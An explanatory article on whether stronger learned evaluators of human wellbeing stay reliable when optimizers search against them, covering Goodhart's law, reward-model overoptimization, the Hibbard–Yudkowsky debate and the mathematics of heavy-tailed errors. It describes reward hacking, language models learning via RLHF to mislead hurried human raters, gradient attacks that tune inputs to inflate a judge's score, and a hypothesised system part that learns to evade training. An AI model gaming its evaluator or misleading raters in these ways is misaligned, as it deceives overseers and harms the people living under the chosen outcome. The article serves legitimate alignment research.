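# Whether more capable evaluators of human wellbeing can stay ahead of the systems that optimize against them

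## What is a wellbeing evaluator, and when does it stay ahead?

A wellbeing evaluator is a learned model that takes a description of how people live and returns a score for how well their lives go. Developers train it on descriptions that people have rated, adjusting it until its scores match the ratings. Researchers are interested in such models because an AI system that acts in the world needs an objective, and the quantities that are easiest to measure are often bad objectives. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, observed that clicks and watch time often leave out wellbeing or work against it, and they suggested that researchers train models to learn wellbeing itself. They also recognized that if a neural network defines what counts as good, and another system is built to maximize that network's output, the second system can score higher by exploiting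 any errors it finds in the network.

The obvious remedy is a network with fewer errors. Researchers disagree about whether this works or whether a strong enough search always finds the errors that remain.

Suppose a town wants to redesign its care for old people. A planning system drafts ten thousand plans, and for each one a forecasting model describes how the residents would live five years on. The evaluator scores every description from 0 to 100, and the town carries out the plan with the highest score. In ordinary cases, such as comparing two existing care homes, the evaluator nearly always ranks them as the residents and their families would. But in the lives it was trained on, people who felt calm every day nearly always had lives that went well, so it gives calm a lot of weight. Most of the plans don't exploit this weakness, but one puts a sedative in everybody's breakfast. Its description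 includes both the sedative and the fact that residents no longer quarrel, worry or go out much. The evaluator gives it 97, and the best of the decent plans gets 93. If the town had compared a dozen plans instead of ten thousand, it would probably have chosen a decent one.

Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. A measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A mild example is students picking easy courses to protect their grade average.

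The planning system in the town is an optimizer, which means any process that searches for outcomes or outputs with a high score. An optimizer can plan, as here, generate many outputs and keep the one that scores best, or train a model step by step towards higher scores. Most of the experimental evidence concerns text, where the evaluator is usually a language model, called a judge, that scores what another model writes. The model being trained is called the policy, and it gradually learns to write what the judge scores highly.

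Checking whether a system has improved or has only learned its evaluator's taste requires a measure other than the evaluator's score. The gold standard is the measure that an experiment treats as the truth, even if it isn't. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found human labels too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They then trained evaluators of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate that model's preferences. As they searched harder for answers that these evaluators scored highly, the gold-standard score first rose and then fell. Overoptimization is the stage at which the evaluator's score keeps rising while the gold-standard score falls, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still defines it in essentially that way. A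 set of thorough tests can serve as the gold standard for a computer program, but nobody has an equivalent for a human life.

### Being right and being hard to fool

A cashier who checks banknotes can be good at her job in two different senses. One is static accuracy, which is how often she is right about a fixed tray of a thousand notes, some of them clumsy copies. An evaluator's static accuracy is how often it is right on a fixed test set that nobody has optimized against it. A forged note that the cashier accepts is a false positive. For an evaluator, a false positive is a bad outcome or a wrong answer that it accepts as good.

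Now suppose a forger watches her for a week. He notices that she checks the watermark and the metal strip but never the serial number, so he prints notes with a perfect watermark and strip but the same serial number on every one. She would still get the same result on the tray, but she accepts nearly all of his notes. Robustness is how well an evaluator performs on inputs chosen to fool it. The forger's notes are adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake.

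Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that such an input need not be a slightly altered copy of a normal one, although the early examples were. He photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision model labelled it only "material". His family weren't certain it was an apple, but they could tell it was fruit. He also defined mistakes by comparison with correct behaviour rather than human opinion, because people fall for illusions too. An attempt to fool a model still counts as an adversarial example if it fails, which makes it possible to measure an error rate on such inputs.

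Goodfellow dates the first human-level results on several standard vision tests to about 2013. In the same year, researchers showed that changes too small for a person to see could make image classifiers give consistently wrong answers. The same kind of system therefore had high static accuracy and poor robustness, and the standards literature now treats the two separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand attacks, such as altering a stop sign so that a vision system reads it as a speed limit sign. The taxonomy does not cover ordinary inaccuracy.

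An evaluator can do well on ordinary test cases and still fail when a system optimizes against it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) warned in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a learned model's error on held-out data does not necessarily reveal how it fails under attack. Deliberately difficult test cases can also be insufficient. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studied judges that score the steps of a mathematical solution. It first measured how the scores changed when solutions were altered in ways fixed beforehand, but noted that this does not reveal how easily an optimizer can exploit the judge. To test that, it took flawed solutions to competition problems and used the judge's own gradients to tune extra strings of input to raise the score regardless of the reasoning.

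Capability here means being right on ordinary cases, and the dispute is over whether more capable evaluators are also more robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, warned that worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average-case performance as systems improve. It also granted that capability often helps, since pre-training makes image classifiers harder to fool and many successful attacks exploit simple incompetence. A cleverer cashier would check serial numbers, but the forger could then look for something else she does not check, and it is not obvious in advance who would run out of ideas first. Gilmer and colleagues mention camouflage and disguise, which fool human eyes, so even an evaluator that matched human judgement exactly would have weaknesses that a search could find.

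### What "staying ahead" could mean

Whether the evaluator or the optimizer is ahead depends on the order in which they move. Goodfellow argued that if the attacker has to commit first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins, but a defender who commits first against an attacker able to adapt has an extremely difficult task. A town that trains its evaluator, freezes it and then runs the planner has made the evaluator commit first, which is the harder position. Adversarial training, which means retraining a model on inputs that fooled it, gives the evaluator another turn, but the optimizer then gets another turn too.

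Whether an evaluator stays ahead also depends on the capability gap, meaning how strong it is relative to the system optimizing against it. Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, considered an AI system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If developers scale up the suggester but not the verifier, the suggester may produce plans that are optimized to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. A commenter, adamShimi, doubted that the gap would generally be large, particularly where developers train both parts by the same method. On this view, developers can manage the gap by keeping the evaluator at least as strong as the optimizer. But people who agree that an evaluator should "stay ahead" can have quite different ideas of what its strength has to achieve.

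They may mean that the evaluator's false positives remain a small share of the outcomes the optimizer finds, even as the optimizer searches harder. Experimenters can measure this share directly wherever a gold standard exists. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did so with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave readers three minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage was correct, and used the verdict of three to five people with no time limit as the gold standard. Then they trained the model to win approval from a learned imitation of human raters. Its answers became hardly any more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward built for this task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one built from general preferences about chatbots. The readers were hurried and started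 from a high error rate, so these figures don't estimate how a capable judge would do. But they do show an evaluator falling behind, with the same people making more mistakes in the same time because the answers had changed.

Or they may mean that fooling the evaluator takes more resources than the optimizer has. People judge locks and ciphers by this standard. According to the FAR.AI essay, the Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were short, while its 2001 successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, has withstood scrutiny ever since. A code-breaker with unlimited computing power could try every key, but the claim is that no real one has enough. An evaluator might likewise be safe if no feasible search could find its errors. The relevant resources are computing time, the number of tries and knowledge of the evaluator's inner workings.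 An optimizer that trains against an evaluator gets many tries, since every training step returns a new score. The comparison with ciphers is also a little flattering to evaluators, because cryptographers can say how many keys an attacker would have to try, and no one has a comparable count for the errors of a learned model.

The residents of the town have to live under the winning plan, so they would not care about the error rate or the cost for its own sake. For them, the evaluator stays ahead if the highest-scoring outcome is still a good one, even if the score overstates it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls a case benign when the score gradually stops being informative under optimization but the true goal still reaches its maximum. In the strong case, the true goal falls to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*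 (2024) had already argued that the difference between such cases depends largely on how often very large errors occur. The FAR.AI essay proposes a similar standard, under which robustness is solved once nobody can practically exploit a system to catastrophic effect, even if an attacker can permanently trick the system out of 10% more resources in a trade.

The same evaluator can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. One that overrates every plan with a large garden is easy to fool, but the town gets a somewhat expensive garden and its residents are fine. Most engineers would call an evaluator excellent if it erred on only one plan in a million, but if that plan is the sedative and the planner finds it, the evaluator's accuracy on the other plans doesn't matter. For wellbeing, the standard that ultimately matters is the quality of the winning outcome. It is also the hardest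 to check, because somebody has to know how good that outcome is, and it may resemble nothing that anyone has rated before.

### Two assumptions

This section assumes that the evaluator sees a true description of the outcome, including everything that bears on how people's lives go. This rules out tampering with the evaluator's input. Volkswagen, for example, sold cars that recognized emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, so working instruments measured exhaust that differed from that of ordinary driving. A planner could similarly have the sedative deleted from the description. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats such interference as one way of gaming a reward and stresses that there are others. In the town, the evaluator saw that the sedative was in the description and still returned 97. Assuming true descriptions favors the evaluator,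 so a failure under this assumption is serious, while a success would still leave the town needing to guard the description against tampering.

The other assumption is that the optimizer need not intend to deceive anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues retell the story of a governor of Delhi who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led citizens to breed cobras and kill them for the money. Unlike the breeders, a search process can exploit a score without knowing that it is doing so. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they act on, explains that a score can track the goal in typical cases but stop tracking it when hard optimization leads to unusual ones. Goodfellow's definition of an adversarial example refers to an attacker's intention, but here selection for high scores can take the attacker's place.

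In best-of-n sampling, one of the methods Gao and colleagues used, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the evaluator selects the one it scores highest. The policy is not trained during this process and never receives the scores, so it cannot adapt to the evaluator's weak spots. Overoptimization still appears once n is large enough.

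## Who expects a more capable evaluator to be enough, and who does not?

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, opened the dispute with a proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He wanted to govern powerful machines by an emotion instead of laws, because a clever enough machine could search any set of laws for loopholes. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as a fixed source of reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they were not. The powerful machines would also learn to predict future happiness, along with measures such as health and wealth, and treat the predictions as rewards.

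Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, because a machine that maximized average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people. He offered a mother's love for each of her children as a better model. His warning was about how to combine different people's happiness, but his main critic doubted that the machine would recognize happiness correctly in the first place.

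Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticized the proposal in a draft book chapter, using it as an example of failure. He asked whether a superintelligent machine with such a recognizer would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it needs a machine that is clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

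### Telling things apart and sorting them

The two men argued about this on public mailing lists in June 2006. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) insisted that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recognizer more accurate than any living person, and that it would certainly not misclassify the tiny pictures.

Yudkowsky (2006), in the same thread, replied that making the recognizer bigger would not help. His standard illustration is a story about the US Army, which he tells at length in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. Researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorts another 100 photographs without a mistake, but when the Pentagon tries it on its own photographs, it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny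 ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. In the thread, Yudkowsky argued that a network the size of a galaxy, given the same photographs, would have made the same mistake. He never found the story's origin and allows that it may not be true.

A week later Yudkowsky separated two abilities that he thought Hibbard had conflated. Any program can tell a tiny smiley from a smiling person, since the two images consist of different pixels. Classifying each one correctly as a smile or not is harder, because the correct answer isn't in the image. In his later essay, he calculated that a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65536 forms, and that there are 2^(2^65536) ways to sort those forms into smiles and everything else. Labelling n of the images leaves 2^(2^65536 − n) sortings that fit the labels perfectly, and some of them count the molecular smiley as a smile.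 Which one the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others, and that tendency need not match what people had in mind.

Hibbard answered that people face the same problem and solve it. He argued that they must agree on most classifications to understand one another, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind rewarded for agreeing with them will learn the same consensus. By then he had also given up the fixed recognizer. In a 2004 revision, one set of learning processes keeps updating the definition of happiness according to whether people agree with it, while another learns how to act. Yudkowsky thought this would only change what the machine made, perhaps from smileys to tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

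Hibbard has turned out to be right about the original example. Developers train current language models on an enormous amount of human writing, which is roughly the consensus he had in mind, so these models can explain that a microscopic smiley is not a happy person. Yudkowsky's count proves that labels alone cannot determine which rule a system learns, but it doesn't show how good the biases of real learners are. Those biases seem to be better than the tank story suggests.

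But Hibbard's argument covers only cases on which people already agree. Yudkowsky's counterexample was Terri Schiavo, an American woman on life support with severe brain damage. A machine that had studied pictures of the living and the dead in ancient Greece would have learned nothing about whether switching off her life support was murder, since no Greek had ever been in that condition. An optimizer that can choose among many outcomes can reach many such cases, and it will choose one if the evaluator overrates it.

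Yudkowsky also thought the plan would fail even with a perfect smile recognizer. While the machine is weak, it can only produce smiles by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles, and the recognizer will correctly classify them as smiling. One reader accepted his general point but thought the smiley faces were a stupid example, and suggested a drug in the water supply that leaves everybody profoundly content. This is similar to the sedative in the town's breakfast, and it is a harder case for Hibbard's original proposal because the people really would look and sound happy.

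### Too intelligent to make that mistake

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented under Yudkowsky's essay that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. He wrote that a superintelligent machine might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had confused them with happy people. Another reader added that a machine stupid enough to confuse the two would fail in many other ways long before it had the chance. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, developed the same idea at greater length, arguing that a machine intelligent enough to overpower humanity would also notice when its reading of a goal clashed with everything else it knew about people.

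The usual reply is that a machine can understand what people meant and still pursue what it was built to pursue. Yudkowsky told Legg that a machine rewarded for smiles will go on producing them even if it knows that smiles are not happiness. The town's planner may understand sedation better than any doctor, but it ranks plans by the evaluator's score, and the sedation plan scores 97. If Loosemore's argument works, it shows that the optimizer will be competent, but the evaluator may be a separate and much weaker network that developers trained earlier.

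Some readers thought this separation was the mistake. One wrote that nobody expects a superintelligence to have a blind spot about falconry or mining engineering, so it would have one about morality only if its goal were kept separate from everything else it learns. Without that separation, its moral judgement would improve along with the rest. Another objected that a machine free to revise its own goal can change it to something trivially easy, such as a counter that always goes up.

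*Complexity of value* gives another reason to treat morality differently from mining engineering. Finding out what is true may have a compact core, so a machine that answers many kinds of factual questions correctly will probably answer new kinds correctly too. Human values, according to the article, have no such core, so a machine that behaves well on familiar problems may go wrong on a very different one. But this is a claim about how learning generalizes, and only experience with actual learners can confirm it.

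### Faces, essays and verdicts

By the 2020s, optimists could point to working models. In 2022 Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, compared human values to human faces. Faces are complicated, and an image with one feature out of place looks badly wrong. Yet image models learned to produce faces that people take for photographs, using examples rather than written rules about where each feature goes. Grace suggested that human values may be complicated in the same way and just as learnable.

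Critics answered that she had looked at the wrong output. An image generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimizer searches for the image that a face recognizer scores highest, which may not resemble a face at all. Similarly, a language model can write decent essays, but the text it rates as most probable is a single word or, with a correction for length, one word repeated until the space runs out. Using a machine to find the best possible essay requires a measure of quality whose highest-scoring text is actually a good essay, and a model's ability to write fluent samples doesn't show that it provides such a measure.

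In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who studies trends in AI, made the argument about language models. He said that models such as GPT-4 already judged outcomes about as people do, so anyone who had expected it to be very hard to specify human values in a usable form should concede that this part had proved easier. His claim bears more directly on wellbeing evaluators than Loosemore's does, because a language model that people can question about any outcome is already an evaluator, and developers can use its verdicts as an objective. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected capable AI to understand human values but had doubted that it would act on them. Whether that fairly describes what they wrote in the 2000s is still disputed.

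Whoever is right about the history, Barnett's argument concerns static accuracy, which is agreement with people on outcomes they have thought to describe. The evaluator in the town had high static accuracy and still gave the sedative plan its top score. So even if Barnett is entirely right about ordinary cases, he hasn't shown that a language model would stay accurate under a search. His argument does remove one reason for pessimism. In 2006 nobody knew whether a machine could learn to judge human happiness roughly as people do. A pessimist today has to argue that a search will find plans that even a good evaluator misjudges.

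Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, denies that a good AI system needs an evaluator that stays reliable when a system optimizes against it, but many plans researchers have proposed rely on one.

### Helpers that the main system can exploit

Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI make the pessimistic case in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. They observe that most plans for making a powerful AI system (the "main system") safe use other AI systems ("helpers") to train or check it. A wellbeing evaluator is one such helper. If the main system exploits its helpers, the plan fails.

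Gleave and colleagues rated several kinds of plan by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. They describe the ratings as subjective.

| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
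| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A wellbeing evaluator that supplies the training signal belongs in the top row, where training directly rewards the main system for fooling the helper. Scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, has the same weakness. In imitation learning, the main system copies recorded human behaviour, so it gains little from deception, but its performance is also limited to about human level.

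Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to get past that ceiling. It lets an imitator put questions to copies of itself, then trains a stronger model on the results. The imitator has an incentive to avoid questions that would cause its copies to make mistakes, which is why the table gives a low rating there. But it is also unusually well placed to find such questions, and one corrupted answer could spread to all the answers that depend on it. Auditing tools inspect the main system but do not train it. If developers keep adjusting a training run until the audit finds no problems, however, they still put some optimization pressure on the audit, much as researchers can overfit to a test set.

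In March 2023 the essay gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the largest scale, a 45% chance that they would solve it only afterwards, and a 35% chance that they would never solve it. These are guesses, based partly on the defeats of superhuman Go programs. A later solution would be too late for the first transformative systems, because developers would have trained them against helpers that were still easy to fool.

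In the online discussion that followed, one critic argued that ordinary training from human feedback does not need a robust evaluator, because developers can keep collecting human ratings of the policy's current outputs and retrain the evaluator on them. When the policy begins to exploit a weak spot, the bad outputs turn up among those that people rate, and the new ratings correct the evaluator. The evaluator only has to be accurate on what the policy currently produces, and only until the next round of ratings. On this view, poor robustness just means that the process needs more ratings. That is a problem of sample efficiency, which has tended to improve as models grow.

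In reply, one of the essay's authors accepted this up to a point but asked how many more ratings the process would need. If the evaluator generalizes well from each correction, the number might grow only linearly. If people have to correct most weak spots one at a time, it could grow exponentially, and developers might as well drop the evaluator and have people score everything. Explicit adversarial training had made models harder to fool but still vulnerable, and he saw no reason to expect more from the implicit kind. He also expected developers to need more ratings once they wanted systems that outperform people, because training would then have to teach new abilities instead of bringing out existing ones. One answer was that predicting people's writing requires a model to be more capable than they are, so its existing abilities might be enough to outperform them.

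They also disagreed about how much harm an exploited evaluator does. The critic expected somewhat worse products, and thought companies would notice the problem early and have strong commercial reasons to fix it. The author feared that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could strengthen some part of the system that works against its developers, and that later corrections might teach that part to evade the training instead of removing it.

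The sample-efficiency reply holds only if the people who give the ratings are hard to fool, as the critic openly said. The hurried readers tested by Wen and colleagues did not meet that condition. The town also faces a delay, since a rater can check a paragraph in minutes, but a care plan's effects on the residents may take years to appear.

### What measurements could settle

Both sides can accept that large models judge ordinary cases well, but they disagree about what happens to the remaining errors as an evaluator grows. If the errors become harder for an optimizer to reach, overoptimization should set in later when experimenters train policies against larger evaluators, and perhaps not at all within any feasible amount of training. If the errors only become rarer, a stronger optimizer should still find them. An experiment that enlarges only the evaluator can't settle this, because developers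 will enlarge the optimizer too.

If the sample-efficiency reply is right, the number of fresh human ratings needed to keep an evaluator accurate during training should fall as models get larger, and it should stay manageable when the policy begins to do things that people cannot. The reply fails if people recognize bad outputs less often as policies improve, which experimenters can measure separately.

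Yudkowsky's point about Schiavo is the hardest to test. An evaluator may agree with people about familiar lives and still be wrong about ways of living that nobody has tried. Until people have thought carefully about such lives, experimenters have no human ratings to compare with the evaluator's, and even then people may disagree.

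## Why does searching for high scores find the evaluator's mistakes?

Suppose the town's evaluator overrates plans as often as it underrates them, so that its mistakes cancel out across all ten thousand plans. The plan with the highest score will still usually be overrated, because a plan's score rises both when it is good and when the evaluator overrates it. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the company that pays the most for an oil field is often the one that overestimated its value the most. How much harm comes from picking the highest-scoring plan depends on what the evaluator's mistakes are like.

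### Errors of ordinary size

Let each plan's score be its true value plus an error. Measure true value so that the average plan has 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Let the error average 0 as well, with standard deviation σ, and let both follow the normal bell curve independently of each other. The expected true value of a plan with score s is then

s / (1 + σ²).

True value contributes 1 of the scores' total variance of 1 + σ², and the formula keeps that share of the score. If σ = 1, half of any plan's lead over the average is luck.

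Take best-of-N sampling with N = 1,000. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's score is therefore about 3.24 × √(1 + σ²), and by the formula its expected true value is 3.24 / √(1 + σ²). That is about 2.3 for σ = 1 and 2.9 for σ = 0.5. Other search sizes work the same way:

| Candidates | Perfect evaluator | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
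|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.35 | 3.44 |

Here a better evaluator always helps and more search never hurts. More search can even make up for a worse evaluator, since the σ = 1 evaluator choosing among a million plans does slightly better than a perfect one choosing among a thousand. The winning plan's score overstates its value (with σ = 1, the top-scoring plan of a thousand scores 4.58 but has a true value of 2.29), but the residents still get a very good plan.

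Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence. If c is the covariance between true value and error, the expected true value becomes s × (1 + c) / (1 + σ² + 2c). A negative c means that the evaluator tends to overrate bad plans. They show that search still helps as long as true value varies more than the error does. With larger errors, search can do harm. If σ = 2 and c = −1.5, the highest-scoring of a thousand plans has an expected true value of −1.15, worse than that of a plan picked at random. But such an evaluator would also prefer the worse of two ordinary plans more often than not, and any test on rated cases would expose it. So if errors are normally distributed, good static accuracy is nearly all the town needs, and Barnett's kind of optimism is justified.

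### Rare, large errors

The high score for the sedative plan is a different kind of error, in which the evaluator is right about almost every plan but badly wrong about a few. Suppose it wrongly gives the top score to a fraction p of the candidates. A search over N candidates finds about pN of these, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or roughly 1 − e^(−pN). One can be enough to make the search choose a bad plan, since no decent plan can outscore it.

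If p is one in a million, a search over 1,000 candidates finds a false top score about one time in a thousand. A search over ten million finds about ten of them, and the chance that it finds none is below one in 20,000. If developers make the evaluator a hundred times better, so that p is one in a hundred million, the search over ten million finds a false top score only about one time in ten, but a search over a billion again finds about ten. To keep the risk constant, p must fall by the same factor that N rises.

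Checking that p has fallen is also hard. If people rate n randomly chosen plans and find no false top score, they can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n. They would have to rate three million plans to show that p is under one in a million, and even that wouldn't make a search over ten million plans safe.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable maximizer of a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless an astronomical number of bits went into specifying the proxy. It also finds that a modest specification can still be useful to an agent of limited capability, so the conclusion depends on how far the agent can search.

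The risk also depends on how rare good outcomes are. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies language models that generate programs until one passes a set of tests. Extra attempts do not make a passing program more likely to be correct. Suppose a model writes a correct program 1% of the time and the tests accept 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the programs that pass are then wrong. If the model wrote a correct program half the time, only about 1% of the programs that pass the same tests would be wrong.

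Stroebl and colleagues checked solutions against a larger set of hidden tests and found that weaker models produced more false positives. Some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers penalized each false positive, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems still unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard, and a pass on a hard problem is more likely to be a mistake. The town has the same difficulty if excellent care plans are about as rare as plans that only look excellent.

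### Why training needs fewer tries

The calculation with pN assumes that the optimizer draws its candidates blindly. Training and gradient search use the scores of earlier candidates to choose the next ones, which can make a rare error much easier to find.

A lock with six dials has a million combinations, so someone guessing at random will probably need hundreds of thousands of tries. If each dial clicks at the right digit, sixty tries are enough. An optimizer can similarly find an evaluator's errors step by step when partly exploiting an error already raises the score. A plan with a calming tea at bedtime might score slightly better than one without, and a stronger tea might score better still. An optimizer that keeps revising its best draft can get from there to the sedative without having to guess it.

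Gradient search, the method used in *Reward Under Attack*, is faster than blind sampling because one calculation shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the score. Training a policy has another advantage, because it makes rewarded tricks more common and the increases compound, whereas blind sampling keeps producing them at the same rate. If each training step makes a trick 10% more common, one that began in one answer out of ten thousand will appear in one out of ten after about 73 steps.

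For these methods, N must be the number of blind draws it would take to find equally high scores, which can be far larger than the number of candidates the evaluator scored. But the methods lose their advantage over blind draws if only the complete flaw raises the score, because the search then has no smaller gains to guide it.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors can be any size, and in general what matters is how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. An error X is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Financial returns are a familiar example of heavy tails.

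The largest of many draws from a heavy-tailed error distribution can be very large. For a power law with P(X > x) = 1/x^α for x above 1, *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives a median of about (K / ln 2)^(1/α) for the largest of K draws. With α = 3, going from a thousand draws to a million raises this median from about 11 to 113. If the errors are normal, the same increase raises the expected maximum only from 3.24 to 4.86 standard deviations.

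Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what this can do to selection. Write the score as V + X, where V is true value and X is the error. Under their conditions,

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

As the required score rises, the outcomes that reach it become no better on average than outcomes picked at random, because nearly all of them each owe their score to one huge error. The proof requires true value V and error X to be independent and V to have a finite mean. It also requires X to be heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, and large true values to be much rarer than equally large errors. If the probability of an error instead falls faster than any exponential as its size grows, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the required score rises.

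Developers often try to prevent such failures by penalizing a policy for moving away from the model it started as. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the probability that the starting model produces output x and P(x) is the probability under the new policy. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples, for comparison, gives a divergence of about 5.9. It seems natural that a policy with a divergence near zero could not have changed much. Kwa and colleagues proved, however, that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there is always a policy whose average score exceeds any chosen number while its divergence stays below any chosen limit, however small.

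Under the power law with α = 3, for example, one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains more than 10 points of average score at a divergence of about 0.15. Only one output in 10^18 scores above a million. A policy that produces one of these in every 100,000 outputs also gains more than 10 points, at a divergence of only about 0.0003. If extreme true values are rare, average true value hardly changes, because nearly all the outputs are the same as before.

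A different penalty discourages this trick. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which averages a power of P(x)/Q(x) instead of its logarithm and so heavily penalizes making a very rare output common. With the power set to 2, the two policies above have divergences of about 11.5 and 18.4, so the more extreme one now gets the larger penalty. The paper proves that, for a family of heavy tails that excludes power laws, capping the Rényi divergence limits how far the average score can rise, but this doesn't guarantee that the outputs get better.

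### How far the theorems apply

It is unclear whether heavy tails occur in real evaluators. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, evaluators trained on human preferences, by scoring 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one plot was ambiguous. Random sampling is a poor way to measure extreme scores, so they also ran a directed search for strings that one of the models overrated. The best string it found scored only about two points above ordinary answers, and the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Making the chatbot produce it 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35, the same as choosing the best of about 1.7 million answers, and would have raised the average score by about 0.02 points.

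That result is reassuring about weak search, but a different optimizer may change the tail. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to exploit a reward model directly, under a KL penalty, the policy's scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has. They otherwise had to create heavy tails artificially, because common reward models seem light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

Developers can also rule out unlimited scores by setting a ceiling. The town's evaluator never scores above 100, so the theorem about unlimited average scores cannot apply to it. But a ceiling doesn't prevent rare false top scores, and the sedative plan needed only 97. A ceiling can also introduce errors when the real stakes are very unequal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system with capped rewards, which has no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

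Independence between error and true value is probably the least realistic assumption, and dropping it mostly makes the outlook worse. Suppose the evaluator rates exceptionally good and exceptionally bad plans perfectly, but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on plans within one standard deviation of the average. Kwa and colleagues use this case to show that errors can mislead a search even when they are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Very high scores come almost entirely from the middling plans, so the expected true value of the top scorers never rises much above one standard deviation over the average, however long the search. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a worse case, in which the largest errors are heavy-tailed and fall on the least valuable outcomes, so true value sinks to its minimum as the score rises.

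Light-tailed errors that are independent of an output's true quality should never produce overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues measured it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors are not independent, and the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be bad. They allow that a better search might still find heavy-tailed errors in the open models, or that the models Gao and colleagues used had them.

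*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers should assume the harmful case and limit optimization, since nobody can tell in advance where the score will stop tracking the goal. This is a reasonable position on who should bear the burden of proof, but it doesn't establish that real errors have the harmful form. The theorem about KL divergence also proves only that a bad policy exists, not that training will find it.

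### Errors the search can reach

An error does no harm if the optimizer never produces the input that triggers it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether this explains which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit. They used 14 kinds of worthless answer to mathematics problems, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:" followed by nothing. Before training, they measured how often the policy wrote each kind and how often each judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates together, then by the number of answers in a training step, and called the result exposure. This is the pN above, with p split into one factor that depends on the optimizer and another that depends on the evaluator.

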